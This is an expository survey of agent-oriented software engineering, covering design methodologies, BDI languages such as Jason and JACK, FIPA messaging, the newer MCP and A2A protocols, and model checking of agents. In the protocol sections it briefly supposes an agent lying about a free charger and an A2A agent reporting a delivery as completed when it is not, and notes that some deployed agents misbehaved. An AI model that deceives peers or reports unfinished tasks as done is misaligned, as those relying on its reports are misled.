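A few of the methodologies included formal checks. A tool for MaSE, another of the established eight, could pass designs for communication between agents to the model checker SPIN. The newer ForMAAD used a theorem prover. Both verified only the design, so programmers could still introduce errors when writing the code.

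### Rival methods and attempts to unify them

A company interested in agents had to choose among more than a dozen methodologies with different concepts and notations. DeLoach (2009), who created MaSE, argued in *Moving multi-agent systems from research to practice* that this was a serious obstacle. DeLoach thought most computing students could define an object or a class, but experienced agent researchers would struggle to agree on what a role, a plan or even an agent was.

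Researchers tried to bring the methods together in several ways. DeLoach, Padgham and Winikoff worked on a common notation. When they redrew their own models in it, Prometheus and O-MaSE, the successor to MaSE, turned out to be more alike than they had appeared. Other researchers proposed shared metamodels, which define concepts and the relations between them. DeLoach found these too complex to be of much practical use.

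DeLoach also thought it unfeasible to merge all the methodologies into one, partly because some techniques are incompatible. For instance, one way of modelling conversations gives strong guarantees but works only for two agents at a time. He preferred "method engineering", in which developers assemble a methodology for each project from compatible parts. A working group at the standards body FIPA published descriptions of several methodologies to make this easier. But with method engineering, newcomers have to make even more decisions before they can start a project.

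Object-oriented design had overcome a similar problem by adopting the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams. *Introduction* (Weyns, Parunak and Shehory, 2009), which summarised a discussion among more than 100 agent researchers and engineers, observed that industry standards such as UML had been much more influential than those from research groups. DeLoach worried that standardising too early would hold back research. The concern was reasonable for researchers, but it meant that practitioners had to wait for a standard.

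### Little evidence of benefit

A common notation would have made the methods easier to learn without giving companies a reason to learn them. DeLoach accepted that for every successful multi-agent system, one could imagine an equally good system without agents. Researchers had not shown that agent methods reduced costs or made software more reliable.

The evidence was thin. Padgham and Winikoff reported that third-year undergraduates had used Prometheus to build working systems, and that a second-year student had designed a manufacturing system with little help. This shows that beginners could learn the method, but no comparison group used object-oriented design. Gómez-Sanz and colleagues compared the estimated costs of agent-oriented and object-oriented development, using data from work for the Spanish company Telefónica. Agent-oriented development had the lower estimated cost, but the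 researchers called the result preliminary and wanted data from larger projects.

Weyns and colleagues added that agent researchers had cut themselves off from mainstream software engineering, whose literature hardly cited their work. These researchers also tended to promote agents as a new way of thinking, when customers wanted to know what the software would do for them. At a 2012 workshop, researchers and industry representatives concluded that clients do not care whether a method is agent-oriented as long as the product works. Clients who are indifferent to the design method may still care about guarantees.

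One industrial project suggests that developers could get the benefits of agents without the special methodologies. Between 2004 and 2007 Weyns worked with the company Egemin on a decentralised transport system for moving loads around sites such as warehouses. According to Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández, the project adapted its design method from those of the Software Engineering Institute, a mainstream research centre.

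The spread of agile development may have made these methods harder to adopt. The Agile Manifesto of 2001 placed working software above comprehensive documentation, and many companies began to build products in short cycles with little design on paper. Methods that require several sets of diagrams and forms fit poorly with this approach. However, neither DeLoach nor Weyns and colleagues listed agile development among the obstacles in 2009. Padgham and Winikoff also intended developers to repeat the phases of Prometheus many times. Agile development probably reduced demand for elaborate design methods of every kind, so it can explain only part of the agent methods' failure.

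### Influence and current state

Tropos had more influence outside agent engineering. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández describe it as a reference point in software engineering, particularly for modelling requirements. Its early-stage diagrams show what people want and whom they depend on, which is useful whether or not the eventual system contains agents.

Part of the credit belongs to i*, which analysts used to study requirements and redesign business processes before Tropos existed. The influence may also have been mainly academic. Bresciani and colleagues wrote that researchers accepted early requirements analysis but that few practitioners carried it out. The ideas in Tropos therefore clearly spread further than the method itself, but this is weak evidence of industrial adoption.

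Most development of these methodologies seems to have ended long ago. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández identified Tropos, Prometheus and INGENIAS as the most active, with work up to 2010 that extended them to new stages of the lifecycle. MaSE was returning as O-MaSE. Gaia had no official tools to maintain, but some of its ideas survive in ASEME, a newer methodology that grew out of work on turning Gaia designs into JADE code and also draws on Tropos. ASEME's developers were still publishing on it in 2022. However, journal articles do not show that anyone is fixing bugs in the tools, and the developers Wrona and colleagues surveyed cared most about maintenance.

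## AgentSpeak, JACK and other agent programming languages

The basic elements of an agent programming language are beliefs, goals and plans. These languages had one clear advantage over design methodologies like Gaia, which was that their users ended up with a running program rather than a set of diagrams. Industry still largely ignored them. Logan, who works in the field, argued in *An Agent Programming Manifesto* (2016) that this was because the languages covered the easy parts of programming an agent and left the hard parts to the programmer, so learning them was rarely worth the effort.

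### From a space-station robot to Jason

The oldest of these systems is the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes its use to control Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI. In the paper's scenario, the robot is an astronaut's assistant on a space station. While fetching a wrench, it notices a warning light for one of the station's jets. It breaks off the errand, finds and corrects the fault, and then goes back for the wrench. Flakey managed much of this in tests.

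Most planning programs of the time worked out a complete sequence of actions before the robot moved. This could take too long, and the robot often learned what it needed to know only on the way. PRS had a library of ready-made procedures, each with a condition describing when it was useful, and selected from them as the robot went along. Some procedures, which Georgeff and Lansky called "metalevel" procedures, dealt with PRS's own reasoning. They chose between competing procedures, worked out how to achieve several goals together, or calculated how much more reasoning the robot had time for.

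Georgeff later directed the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, which developed PRS further. Former members of the institute then built JACK, which adds beliefs, goals and plans to the Java language. Their company, Agent Oriented Software (AOS), released JACK in 1997, according to *AOS drives AI innovation* (Levick, 2023).

A more theoretical branch began in 1996, when Anand Rao, who also worked at the institute, published AgentSpeak(L). Unlike PRS, which was complicated and had no exact mathematical definition, AgentSpeak(L) was exactly defined and small enough to reason about, partly because Rao left out the metalevel. At first there was no software to run it. Jason, one of the best-known implementations, extends AgentSpeak(L) and runs on Java. By 2009 people were downloading Jason more than 500 times a month, and universities in 15 countries taught with it.

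### One reasoning cycle

The short program below, in Jason's version of AgentSpeak, controls the hospital delivery robot once someone has loaded a parcel.

```
+!deliver(Parcel, Ward) : battery(ok)
    <- !go_to(Ward); hand_over(Parcel).

+!deliver(Parcel, Ward) : battery(low)
    <- !recharge; !deliver(Parcel, Ward).

+battery(low) : true
    <- !recharge.

+!recharge : true
    <- !go_to(charger); plug_in.

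+!go_to(Place) : at(Place)
    <- true.

+!go_to(Place) : not at(Place)
    <- move_towards(Place); !go_to(Place).
```

Each plan starts with a trigger, followed by a condition after the colon and steps after the arrow. In a trigger, "+!" means a new goal and "+" alone means a new belief. In the steps, "!" marks a subgoal, which needs its own plan, while "plug_in" and "move_towards" are actions that the robot's hardware carries out.

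Suppose a nurse tells the robot to take parcel 7 to ward 12. The interpreter, the program that runs the agent, then goes through these steps:

1. It records the new goal, deliver(parcel7, ward12), as an event.
2. It looks for relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event. The two "deliver" plans match.
3. It checks which relevant plans are applicable, meaning that their condition is true according to the robot's current beliefs. The battery is fine, so only the upper "deliver" plan qualifies.
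4. It commits to an applicable plan, which becomes an intention. If several plans are applicable, the choice depends on the platform. JACK, for example, can go by the order in which the programmer wrote them.
5. It picks one of the robot's current intentions and executes a step of it. Here the step is the subgoal go_to(ward12), which becomes a new event, and the cycle starts again.

The interpreter chooses a plan for reaching the ward only when the robot needs one, so the choice reflects the latest information. BDI languages also help when a plan fails. If a shut fire door stops the robot, the interpreter usually abandons the current plan and tries another applicable one for the same goal, such as a route through the basement. If the programmer has not written such an alternative, the failure passes up to the delivery goal.

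### Two goals at once

Now suppose the battery runs low when the robot is halfway along a corridor, with the ward at one end and the charger at the other. The new belief battery(low) triggers the third plan, and the robot acquires a second intention, to recharge. Logan notes that most BDI languages give each intention a turn by default. The robot therefore moves a little towards the ward, then a little towards the charger, and so on until the battery is empty. Each plan is sensible by itself, but together they violate both of the robot's requirements.

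The condition battery(ok) in the delivery plan doesn't prevent this, because the interpreter checked it only when it adopted the plan. The programmer has several ways to solve the problem, but all have drawbacks:

- **Make recharging "atomic".** No other plan can then run until recharging is finished. This stops the dithering, but the robot will turn back even if it is two metres from the ward, and it can't carry out any other task while it charges.
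- **Drop the delivery and restart it later.** The low-battery plan must then name every goal that recharging might disturb, and the programmer has to revise it whenever the robot gets a new kind of task.
- **Replace Jason's rule for choosing the next intention.** A new rule could weigh distance, charge and urgency, but the programmer has to write it in Java.

Logan considers a more general remedy, in which each plan includes a test of the agent's other intentions. He objects that this would remove one of the main attractions of BDI languages, which is that a programmer can write a plan without looking at all the others. Adding a plan could then require changes to many existing ones.

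The same difficulty arises with other decisions on Logan's list, including how to estimate an intention's progress, what to do when progress stalls and when to give up a goal. Most BDI languages also had no built-in way to represent costs, deadlines or how long an action takes, so a programmer could not state the facts a good decision depends on.

Researchers had produced partial solutions by 2016. In one that Logan describes, the agent compares the requirements and effects of each way of achieving a goal, and postpones any new goal that might interfere with existing ones. In another, the agent prioritizes the intention most likely to become impossible if circumstances change. None of this work had become a standard part of the popular platforms. Logan also complained that Jason programs could not easily inspect their own intentions. The release notes for Jason (2024) list an action for this,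 added in September 2020, but the programmer still has to decide how to use the information.

PRS had metalevel procedures for some of these decisions in 1987. AgentSpeak(L) left them out, which made the language easier to define exactly and helped researchers who wanted to prove things about agent programs. But it also lacked much of what a programmer would need to write an agent with several competing goals.

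### Logan's cost-benefit argument

Logan identifies only two features that nearly all BDI languages share: choosing among ready-made plans according to events and beliefs, and some help when a plan fails. These features alone are enough to write agents whose plans never conflict, that accept every new goal for which they have a plan, and that pursue a goal until every plan for it has failed. In the terms used earlier, such agents are blindly committed.

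A competent Java programmer can write most such behaviour with only a little more code. A BDI language therefore saves little time, and the programmer first has to learn an unfamiliar way of thinking. The programmer also still has to write the hardest parts of the agent in Java, as with the robot's two goals.

Logan expected the benefit to shrink further. Mainstream programmers had begun to use reactive programming, in which a program responds to streams of events. This covers much of what a BDI interpreter does when it matches events to plans, and the software can test simple conditions in millionths of a second. The original reason for ready-made plans had also weakened. Logan estimates that available computing power had grown about 100,000-fold since Georgeff and Lansky's paper. By 2012 the best planning programs could solve more than half of one international competition's problems in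 under a tenth of a second each, so in some settings a robot could work out a new plan when it needed one.

Some colleagues thought that agent languages only needed more time, as object-oriented languages had. Logan replied that object-oriented languages spread because of a forcing application, a new kind of product so hard to build with old tools that developers switch to new ones. Graphical interfaces were awkward to program in C, so developers moved to languages such as C++. The obvious counterparts for agent languages were simple autonomous vehicles and robots that plan their own tasks, but developers were already building these without agent languages.

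This is a strong argument against waiting, but a weaker explanation of why developers chose other tools. Much of the work on a driverless car is recognising objects and controlling the vehicle, and beliefs and plans offer little help with either. Developers could have ignored BDI languages for that reason even if the languages had handled conflicting goals perfectly.

Logan also compares the effort of learning a BDI language with the time it saves, but he measured neither. PRS is a partial counterexample to his remedy, because it offered some of the features he wanted to add and never became a mainstream tool, although its complexity and the slow computers of the time may explain this.

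### Other explanations

Winikoff advised his colleagues to stop designing agent languages because the applications he examined mostly needed coordination between agents. Logan thought this advice could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Developers may have built coordination systems because the available languages gave them too little help building anything more intelligent.

We can't settle this disagreement from the record, which contains only the applications that people built. The record does show why it was easier to persuade companies to use coordination techniques. Logan points out that auctions and game theory often come with theoretical guarantees, and that programmers can implement them in any language. A company could therefore use the algorithm without adopting an agent language.

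Koen Hindriks, who created the agent language GOAL, put more emphasis on engineering. In Logan's summary, Hindriks wanted better tools, more attention to ease of use, speed and testing, and easy access to other AI techniques from within an agent program. Logan accepted that poor tools did some harm but doubted that they were the main obstacle. Early programming environments for C++ were worse than those for C, but developers adopted C++ anyway because it made certain products easier to build.

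The C++ comparison only partly supports Logan. C programmers could keep most of their code and knowledge when they moved to C++, whereas a BDI language required a new way of organising a program. People will put up with bad tools if the benefit is large and the change is small. But poor tools cannot fully explain why BDI languages stayed niche, since AOS sold a commercial product with support and training.

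One of the two reasons Dignum and Dignum (2020) gave in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* for what they called the field's failure was that people outside the agent community had no ready-to-use platform. In deep learning, by contrast, a newcomer could download software and quickly start on a real problem. Taken literally, their claim is too strong, because anyone could download Jason, but it is more convincing as a claim about effort. They observed that many actions are easier to describe as ordinary step-by-step procedures, and that BDI programs for real problems often became convoluted.

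Their other reason was that agent technology did not capture essential features of the problems researchers applied it to. Video games looked like an ideal market because a character with goals would behave consistently over time and could react to the player while still pursuing its own plans. But a game character also has a body, and a BDI reasoning cycle controls movement poorly. Developers could have used BDI for tactics and other software for movement, but Dignum and Dignum found no good account of how the two should interact, such as when a stumble should change the character's tactical plan.

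Dignum and Dignum agree with Logan that the languages suited too few problems, but they disagree about what was missing. Logan wanted agents to reason more thoroughly about their goals. Dignum and Dignum thought that the rational pursuit of goals was too narrow a model, because people often act from habit, social convention or split-second judgement. They proposed agents that normally follow the standard behaviour for a social situation and deliberate only when the situation is unclear. This might suit game characters and social simulations, but a hospital robot with a nearly empty battery needs the kind of reasoning that Logan wanted.

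Specialists in other programming languages also objected. *Overloading "Agents"* (2013), a blog post by a researcher in parallel programming, dismissed agent languages as a "poor-mans Erlang". Erlang is a language for building systems from many independent processes that exchange messages and recover from failures. The criticism applies mainly to platforms such as JADE, whose agents are close to ordinary objects that send messages. The post accepts that Jason deserves the name "agent", because its interpreter uses reasoning to decide what to run. But the post suggests that agent languages had little to offer developers who only wanted independent, communicating components, because Erlang was already a well-engineered tool for building them.

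### Two companies from one institute

The experience of Agentis Software is puzzling if BDI languages saved so little effort. The Australian institute set up Agentis in the late 1990s to sell its technology. When the institute closed in 1999, Agentis took over its remaining staff and intellectual property. Steve Benfield and two colleagues presented the company's case at the main agent conference in 2006. *Making a strong business case for multiagent technology* reported large productivity gains, and Logan cites it as evidence that developers can be significantly more productive in BDI languages than in languages such as Java. Agentis still failed to establish itself.

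Logan answered that faster programming matters only if many applications need mainly the features that BDI languages provide, and he saw little evidence that they do. Suppose a project takes 100 working days, including 40 of coding, and a BDI language makes coding four times as fast. Coding then takes 10 days, and the project takes 70. If the language suits only half of the code, the project takes 85 days. A team that needs 60 working days to learn the language would then have to complete four such projects to recover that time.

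A comparison of programming speed leaves out other costs. A customer has to find people who can maintain the program for years, and depends on a small supplier for the language. If the supplier fails, the customer may have to rewrite everything in Java. These risks made caution about Agentis reasonable even if its figures were accurate. The figures also came from a company with a product to sell, and buyers could not assume that programmers new to BDI would achieve the same gains.

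Logan proposed that the field judge a new feature by whether programmers still have to write something themselves, rather than by how quickly they write it or how many mistakes they make. This fits his view that the languages did too little, but it would not have helped Agentis much, because a business buying software tools wants to know about time and errors.

AOS, the maker of JACK, came from the same institute and survived. Levick reports that the company soon found a niche in modelling air combat for Australia's defence research organisation. AOS Group's *About Us* lists the UK Ministry of Defence and several branches of the Australian armed forces among the organisations it has worked with. Logan mentions military simulation as one of the few areas where the benefits of agent languages outweigh their drawbacks. He adds that every mature application in Müller and Fischer's survey that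 clearly used a BDI platform used JACK.

Several features of combat simulation probably helped. Pilots' tactics already resemble BDI plans because they specify what to do in a given situation. The simulator supplies the agent's beliefs and moves its aircraft, so developers avoid much of the difficulty that Dignum and Dignum describe in games. The customer also wants to study the simulated pilot's decisions, so explicit goals and plans are part of the product. An insurance company mostly wants its claims processed and has little reason to care how the program represents intentions.

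AOS has since tried to move from simulation to decisions about real aircraft. Its Intelligent Battlespace Advisor assigns a software agent to every aircraft or ship a defence force tracks. Andrew Lucas, the company's managing director, gave Levick the example of a civilian flight running half an hour early. A system that only looked for unusual patterns would probably raise an alarm, but the advisor could use wind data to work out that a 100-knot tailwind explained the early arrival. If an alert is a nuisance, the officers can trace the plan behind it and have the analysts change that plan.

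This account comes from a trade magazine article that AOS reprinted, and it relies on the company's own director. AOS Group's *From Hypersonics to Large Balloons* describes the advisor as a completed proof of concept, which is well short of a system in regular operation. The ability to trace an alert helps officers find out why the program ignored an aircraft, but it does not prove that the program will never ignore a hostile one.

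AOS Group's survival shows that BDI languages can support a specialised business but, like the AgentLink showcase systems, it is weak evidence that other developers adopted them. The company's *Software Agent Platforms* still lists JACK, whose last stable release dates from 2015, and CoJACK, an extension that simulates fatigue and fear. The company now concentrates on C-BDI, a newer platform it developed in C++ with Australian and British defence organisations.

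Two companies are too few to show that choosing defence made the difference. AOS may also have had better managers or more patient customers. But the contrast fits Logan's argument, since the company that survived was the one whose customers had a particular use for explicit beliefs, goals and plans.

### Combining BDI with machine learning

AOS now combines BDI with machine learning. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists a weed-control robot called Kelpie among the company's projects. Kelpie uses both BDI agents and deep learning. Agent researchers have proposed similar designs, in which learned components handle some behaviours and a BDI program supervises them or makes the high-level decisions.

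A language model could in principle also make the choices that BDI languages leave to the programmer, such as whether the hospital robot should deliver its parcel before recharging. That would save the programmer work, but the decisions would no longer follow from plans that an expert can read. The program would therefore lose some of the transparency that AOS presents as its main advantage over machine learning.

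AI coding tools could reduce the effort of learning a BDI language, which is one side of Logan's comparison, but they also reduce the effort of writing the same behaviour in Java. Unless the tools help much more with BDI languages than with Java, which has far more published code to train them on, they give developers little new reason to switch.

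## Agent communication standards, from FIPA to language-model agents

A program written in Jason or JACK may have to work with an agent that another company wrote in another language. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit founded in 1996, published standards to make this possible. By 2002 its members were 56 companies and universities. About twenty years later, agents built on large language models created the demand that FIPA had hoped for, but developers wrote new standards instead of using FIPA's.

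### What "inform" means

Agent researchers based their idea of a message on speech-act theory, which is the philosophical view that speaking is a way of acting, as in making a promise or giving an order. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, traces one early message language, KQML, to a US military research programme that began around 1990. KQML's definitions were loose, and its users developed incompatible dialects. FIPA hoped to avoid this by defining every type of message in logic.

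The library that FIPA (2002) issued as a standard contains 22 types of message, including request, agree, refuse, propose and inform. An agent that uses one of them must follow the library's definition, though the only type that every agent has to support is "not-understood". Suppose that hospital robot A tells robot B, from another manufacturer, that their shared charging point is free:

```
(inform
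  :sender   (agent-identifier :name robotA)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name robotB))
  :content  "((free charger1))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology hospital)
```

The ontology is a shared vocabulary, which the two manufacturers must agree on separately. FIPA defines "inform" itself in two lines, where i is the sender, j the receiver and φ the statement:

FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

RE: Bⱼφ

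The feasibility precondition (FP) must be true before the sender may send the message. Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j already believes either that φ is true or that it is false, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but leans one way. Robot A must therefore believe that the charger is free, and must not believe that robot B already has a view on this. The rational effect (RE) is the purpose of the message, in this case to make robot B believe that the charger is free. FIPA does not guarantee this effect. Robot B may conclude that robot A believes the charger is free, but whether it adopts the belief depends on how much it trusts robot A.

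The definition rules out some ordinary conversation. An agent that closes a negotiation by repeating the agreed price violates it, because the agent believes the other side already knows the price. The definition also requires agents to be sincere. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, and left those cases outside the standard. This was a large omission for agents that might bargain for rival firms.

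Even perfect compliance would guarantee little about behaviour, since an agent remains free to ignore a request, including a request to stop.

### A meaning that nobody can check

Suppose robot A tells robot B that a charger is free, but robot B drives there and finds it occupied. Robot A may have lied to get robot B out of the way, its sensor may have been wrong, or a third robot may have plugged in after the message was sent. Only the lie breaks FIPA's standard, and robot B can't tell which happened from the message alone.

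Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected to such definitions because nobody can determine the beliefs and intentions of independently built agents in a uniform way. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, treated a rule like "the sender believes φ" as a specification, so checking an agent against it should be ordinary program verification. But the obstacle already described for BDI agents applied here too, because even with robot A's source code, an engineer could not tell which parts amounted to a belief.

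Wooldridge's solution replaced belief with a mathematical notion of knowledge. Robot A's state consists of its current place in its program and the values of its variables. Robot A knows φ if φ is true in every possible situation of the whole system where it is in that same state. Suppose the program sends "the charger is free" from only one line, and can reach that line only when nothing is plugged in. At that line, robot A knows that the charger is free, and an engineer can prove from the program that the message is legitimate. Wooldridge gave such a proof for a simple example system.

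However, the proof needs a model of every program in the system, because what robot A knows depends on which situations can arise. Rival manufacturers would therefore have to share their code or something close to it. Knowledge in this sense also implies truth. If robot A's sensor can fail, it may read "free" when the charger is occupied, so robot A never knows that the charger is free and may never say so. The engineer can avoid this by leaving sensor failure out of the model, but that brings back the specification gap. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept, not as a standard.

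Singh preferred to define messages by the public commitments they create. Robot A's message commits it to the claim that the charger is free. If a log shows that the charger was occupied at that moment, robot A has broken its commitment, whatever it believed. Commitments are much easier to check than beliefs when agents are unfamiliar with each other, but the check comes after the event and does not show that an agent will keep its commitments.

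*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) defined the meaning of a message as the exact change it makes to the receiving AgentSpeak program, such as adding a belief. Engineers can check agents against such a definition, but only if the agents are written in AgentSpeak, and FIPA's purpose was to connect agents written in different languages.

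### JADE and its condition in 2024

These arguments may have mattered less to developers than to researchers. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* that the debate about meaning had crowded out practical issues that developers needed to settle to build robust systems.

JADE, the best-known platform based on FIPA's standards, supports their complaint. Written in Java and dating from 1999, it runs agents on several computers, carries messages between them and provides a "yellow pages" directory where agents advertise services. But the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* acknowledges that JADE itself does not explicitly take the meaning of FIPA's messages into account. A JADE agent can "inform" another agent of anything, even if it has no beliefs. The add-on introduces some checks, such as rejecting an "inform" message that contains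 an action instead of a statement.

In practice, most JADE users got a way to send messages with standard labels. Singh and Wooldridge's objection to the definitions was right, but it does little to explain why industry stayed away, because programmers could ignore the definitions.

The state of the software is a better one, at least for recent years. In their 2024 comparison of agent platforms, Wrona and colleagues audited JADE's code and found several serious problems:

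- **Age.** JADE targeted Java 1.5, a version from 2004, when Java 23 was current. It still ran on newer versions, but it relied on features that Java's developers had marked for removal. Its latest release was from December 2022 and the one before that from 2017.
- **Documentation.** About 41% of JADE's methods had documentation, compared with about 93% for Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. The user guides dated from around 2010.
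- **Faults.** Users had reported around 2005 that JADE could lose messages travelling between platforms. The fault was still there, and JADE had no public list where users could follow such problems.
- **Testing.** JADE prevents other code from getting hold of a running agent, because agents are supposed to be autonomous. This also obstructs the automated tests that companies expect to run.

Other platforms had different weaknesses. Jadex had documentation for 80% of its methods, but its code contained many unfinished features. SPADE, a platform written in Python, had much cleaner code but only about 20 classes, compared with around 700 in JADE. It also had a memory problem that had gone unfixed for years.

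The audit also found 17,431 severe warnings in JADE's code, but this figure means little without a count for a successful framework of similar size. The documentation result is more useful because it comes with a comparison.

Most of these findings explain why a company would reject JADE in 2024, but they are less relevant to 2005, when Java 1.5 was new. Low adoption may even have caused the decay, since a platform with few paying users can't support many maintainers. Wrona and colleagues describe such a cycle, in which a lack of industrial applications reduces the need to improve the tools. The lost messages are more revealing because that fault stayed open for nearly twenty years. It affects communication between separate platforms, which was the main purpose of FIPA's standards, so its persistence suggests that few people depended on such communication.

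### Web services and other rivals

Many early agent projects aimed at open systems, in which agents with different owners would find one another and do business. By the mid-2000s, web services had taken the lead in this market. A company that offers a web service publishes a description of the operations that other companies' programs can call over the internet and the data each operation needs.

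Web services fitted the software companies already had. The web was becoming the normal platform for business software, and a programmer could call a web service from an existing program. To use FIPA's standards in full, a company had to install an agent platform, learn a formal content language and find partners who had done the same. JADE's developers eventually released an add-on that exposed agents as web services.

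A web service description does not define meaning any better than FIPA did. It may specify that an operation called "getPrice" takes a product code and returns a number, but not whether the price includes tax. Programmers learned these details from the documentation, or by calling the other company, and wrote their code accordingly. FIPA's logic was intended for agents that would work out for themselves how to interact with unfamiliar agents, and hardly any companies had such agents.

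Competing technologies later provided other parts of what agents offered. Wrona and colleagues mention microservices, small programs that a company can deploy separately, and event-driven designs, in which programs react to messages as they arrive. They also suggest that industry may have accepted Akka, a framework for components that communicate by messages, partly because it hides agent concepts from the programmer.

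### New protocols for language-model agents

The rise of language-model agents was close to a natural experiment. Logan had argued that agent languages lacked an application that would force their adoption, and language-model agents might have been one. Demand for these agents grew very quickly while FIPA's standards, JADE and Jason were all free, but developers took up new protocols and new frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI.

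The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began developing it at Anthropic in the summer of 2024, and the company released it that November. To make a hospital's lifts available to an AI agent, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server. The server provides a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the data it accepts. One might be "call_lift", described as "sends a lift to the given floor", with a whole number as input. The language model uses the description to determine when to call the tool, and the application sends the request.

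Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, connects agents to each other. SerpApi's *The State of MCP* (2026) likewise describes MCP as being for tools and A2A for communication between agents. An agent using A2A publishes a "card" that lists its skills. Other agents can send it tasks, which pass through standard stages such as "working", "input required" and "completed".

| | FIPA | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
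| What it connects | Agents to agents | AI applications to tools and data | Agents to agents |
| What it specifies | Types of message, and their meaning in terms of beliefs and intentions | How to list and call tools, and how to authorise access | How to advertise skills, and the stages of a task |
| Usual form of the content | Logic, with an agreed vocabulary | Ordinary language, with defined formats for data | Ordinary language, files and data |
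| What it leaves open | How to check an agent's beliefs | Whether a tool does what its description says | Whether a "completed" task was done properly |

Neither of the new protocols has an equivalent of FIPA's feasibility precondition. An MCP application can reject the word "twelve" as a floor because it isn't a numeral, but it can't detect that the model picked the wrong floor. An A2A agent can report a delivery as completed when the parcel is in the lift. Both protocols leave the agent's conduct to its developer, and some agents deployed in 2026 misbehaved badly.

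MCP has nonetheless spread fast. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report more than 700 million downloads of its development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. More than 2,500 people have contributed to the project. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (December 2025).

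Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same kit every time they rebuild a program. But figures for actual use also show rapid growth. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), tool calls through OpenAI were 98 times as high in August 2026 as in January, and one company, Resend, received more than a million calls in a month. With this much use outside Anthropic, MCP counts as adopted.

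These figures are for MCP, but A2A is the closer counterpart to FIPA's standards. The MCP figures show huge demand for connecting agents to tools, but give much less evidence of demand for conversations between independent agents.

### Is the industry reinventing the wheel?

Botti argues that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for intelligent agents and "multiagentic AI" for multi-agent systems. He complains that people who use the new terms overlook decades of research on communication languages, platform standards, coordination, automated negotiation, trust and reputation. He wants developers to build this work into language-model agents instead of starting again.

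A2A is some evidence for his complaint. FIPA already had messages for requesting a task, agreeing to it, refusing it and reporting failure, and A2A's stages overlap with much of this.

The older methods assumed that programmers wrote an agent's beliefs and plans by hand. A Jason programmer writes "battery(low)" as a belief and can point to the plan it triggers. A language model's behaviour comes from its training and the text it is given, and there is no agreed way to identify its belief about the battery. FIPA's definition of "inform" is therefore even harder to apply to a language model than to the programs Wooldridge had in mind. A formal content language is also less necessary, because a language model can read descriptions written for people.

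Plans have changed in a similar way. Anthropic's "skills" are instructions to a model for carrying out a kind of task. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public trial in which MCP servers supply skills along with their tools. A skill serves some of the same purposes as a BDI plan, but its author can write it in English, and no interpreter guarantees that the model will follow it.

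This reply is convincing for agent languages and FIPA's definitions, but it does not cover everything on Botti's list. An auction does not depend on how bidders represent their beliefs, and a reputation system needs only a record of what each agent did. Singh's commitments would also work for language models, because they depend on messages and events that other parties can observe. Developers who ignore this research may well repeat old mistakes.

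### Explanations that the episode rules out

The episode shows that a lack of demand for agents can't fully explain the low adoption of agent methods, since very little of the new demand went to JADE or Jason. Developers will also learn a new agent standard quickly when it solves an immediate problem, as MCP's millions of monthly downloads within a year of its release show, so the low adoption can't be explained by developers being too conservative to learn one.

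Several other explanations survive, and the episode can't separate them because MCP differed from FIPA's standards in so many ways at once:

- **Immediate usefulness.** Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that MCP's original purpose was to connect a single AI application to a program on the same computer. One developer could therefore benefit from it without waiting for anyone else, whereas FIPA's standards paid off only when separately built agents met.
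- **Compatibility.** MCP servers can wrap existing software. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe one that lets an AI agent direct robots without any changes to the robots' code.
- **Maintenance.** MCP's developers published five versions of the specification between November 2024 and July 2026. The July 2026 version made it easier to spread requests over many servers, which large companies needed.
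- **Backing.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Block co-founded the foundation that now looks after MCP, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. FIPA had corporate members too, but some of MCP's backers also controlled the AI applications that most people used.

The episode is weaker evidence about proof. Developers of language-model agents had no protocol with a working guarantee of good behaviour to choose from, so we can't infer that they would have rejected one. But MCP became a standard without such a guarantee, which counts against the hope that growing use of agents will be enough to create a market for verified ones.

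## Model checking of agent programs

Researchers also built tools that prove properties of agents, and these are the closest precedent for formal AI safety. The best developed tools check belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, which represent beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, so a model checker can test formulas about them.

### Running the agent inside the checker

The first tools translated agent programs into the input languages of existing model checkers. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), the earliest significant one translated programs in a variant of AgentSpeak for SPIN, a general-purpose checker. This was inefficient, and because the proof covered only the translated program, a translation error could hide an error in the agent.

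Agent Java PathFinder (Agent JPF) checks the program itself. It extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that runs a Java program in a modified virtual machine and explores every path the program could take. Its interpreters for BDI languages are written in Java, so the checker runs the interpreter, which runs the agent. The applied studies below use Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification.

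Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, set out the method, which for a single agent works like this:

1. The engineer goes through the program and lists every perception that could affect it.
2. Each time the agent takes in information, the checker supplies one combination of these perceptions. It later comes back to the same point and supplies the others.
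3. The interpreter runs its usual reasoning cycle on that input.
4. The checker compares the agent's beliefs, goals and actions with the formula. If they violate it, the checker prints the run that led there. Otherwise it continues until it has covered every reachable state.

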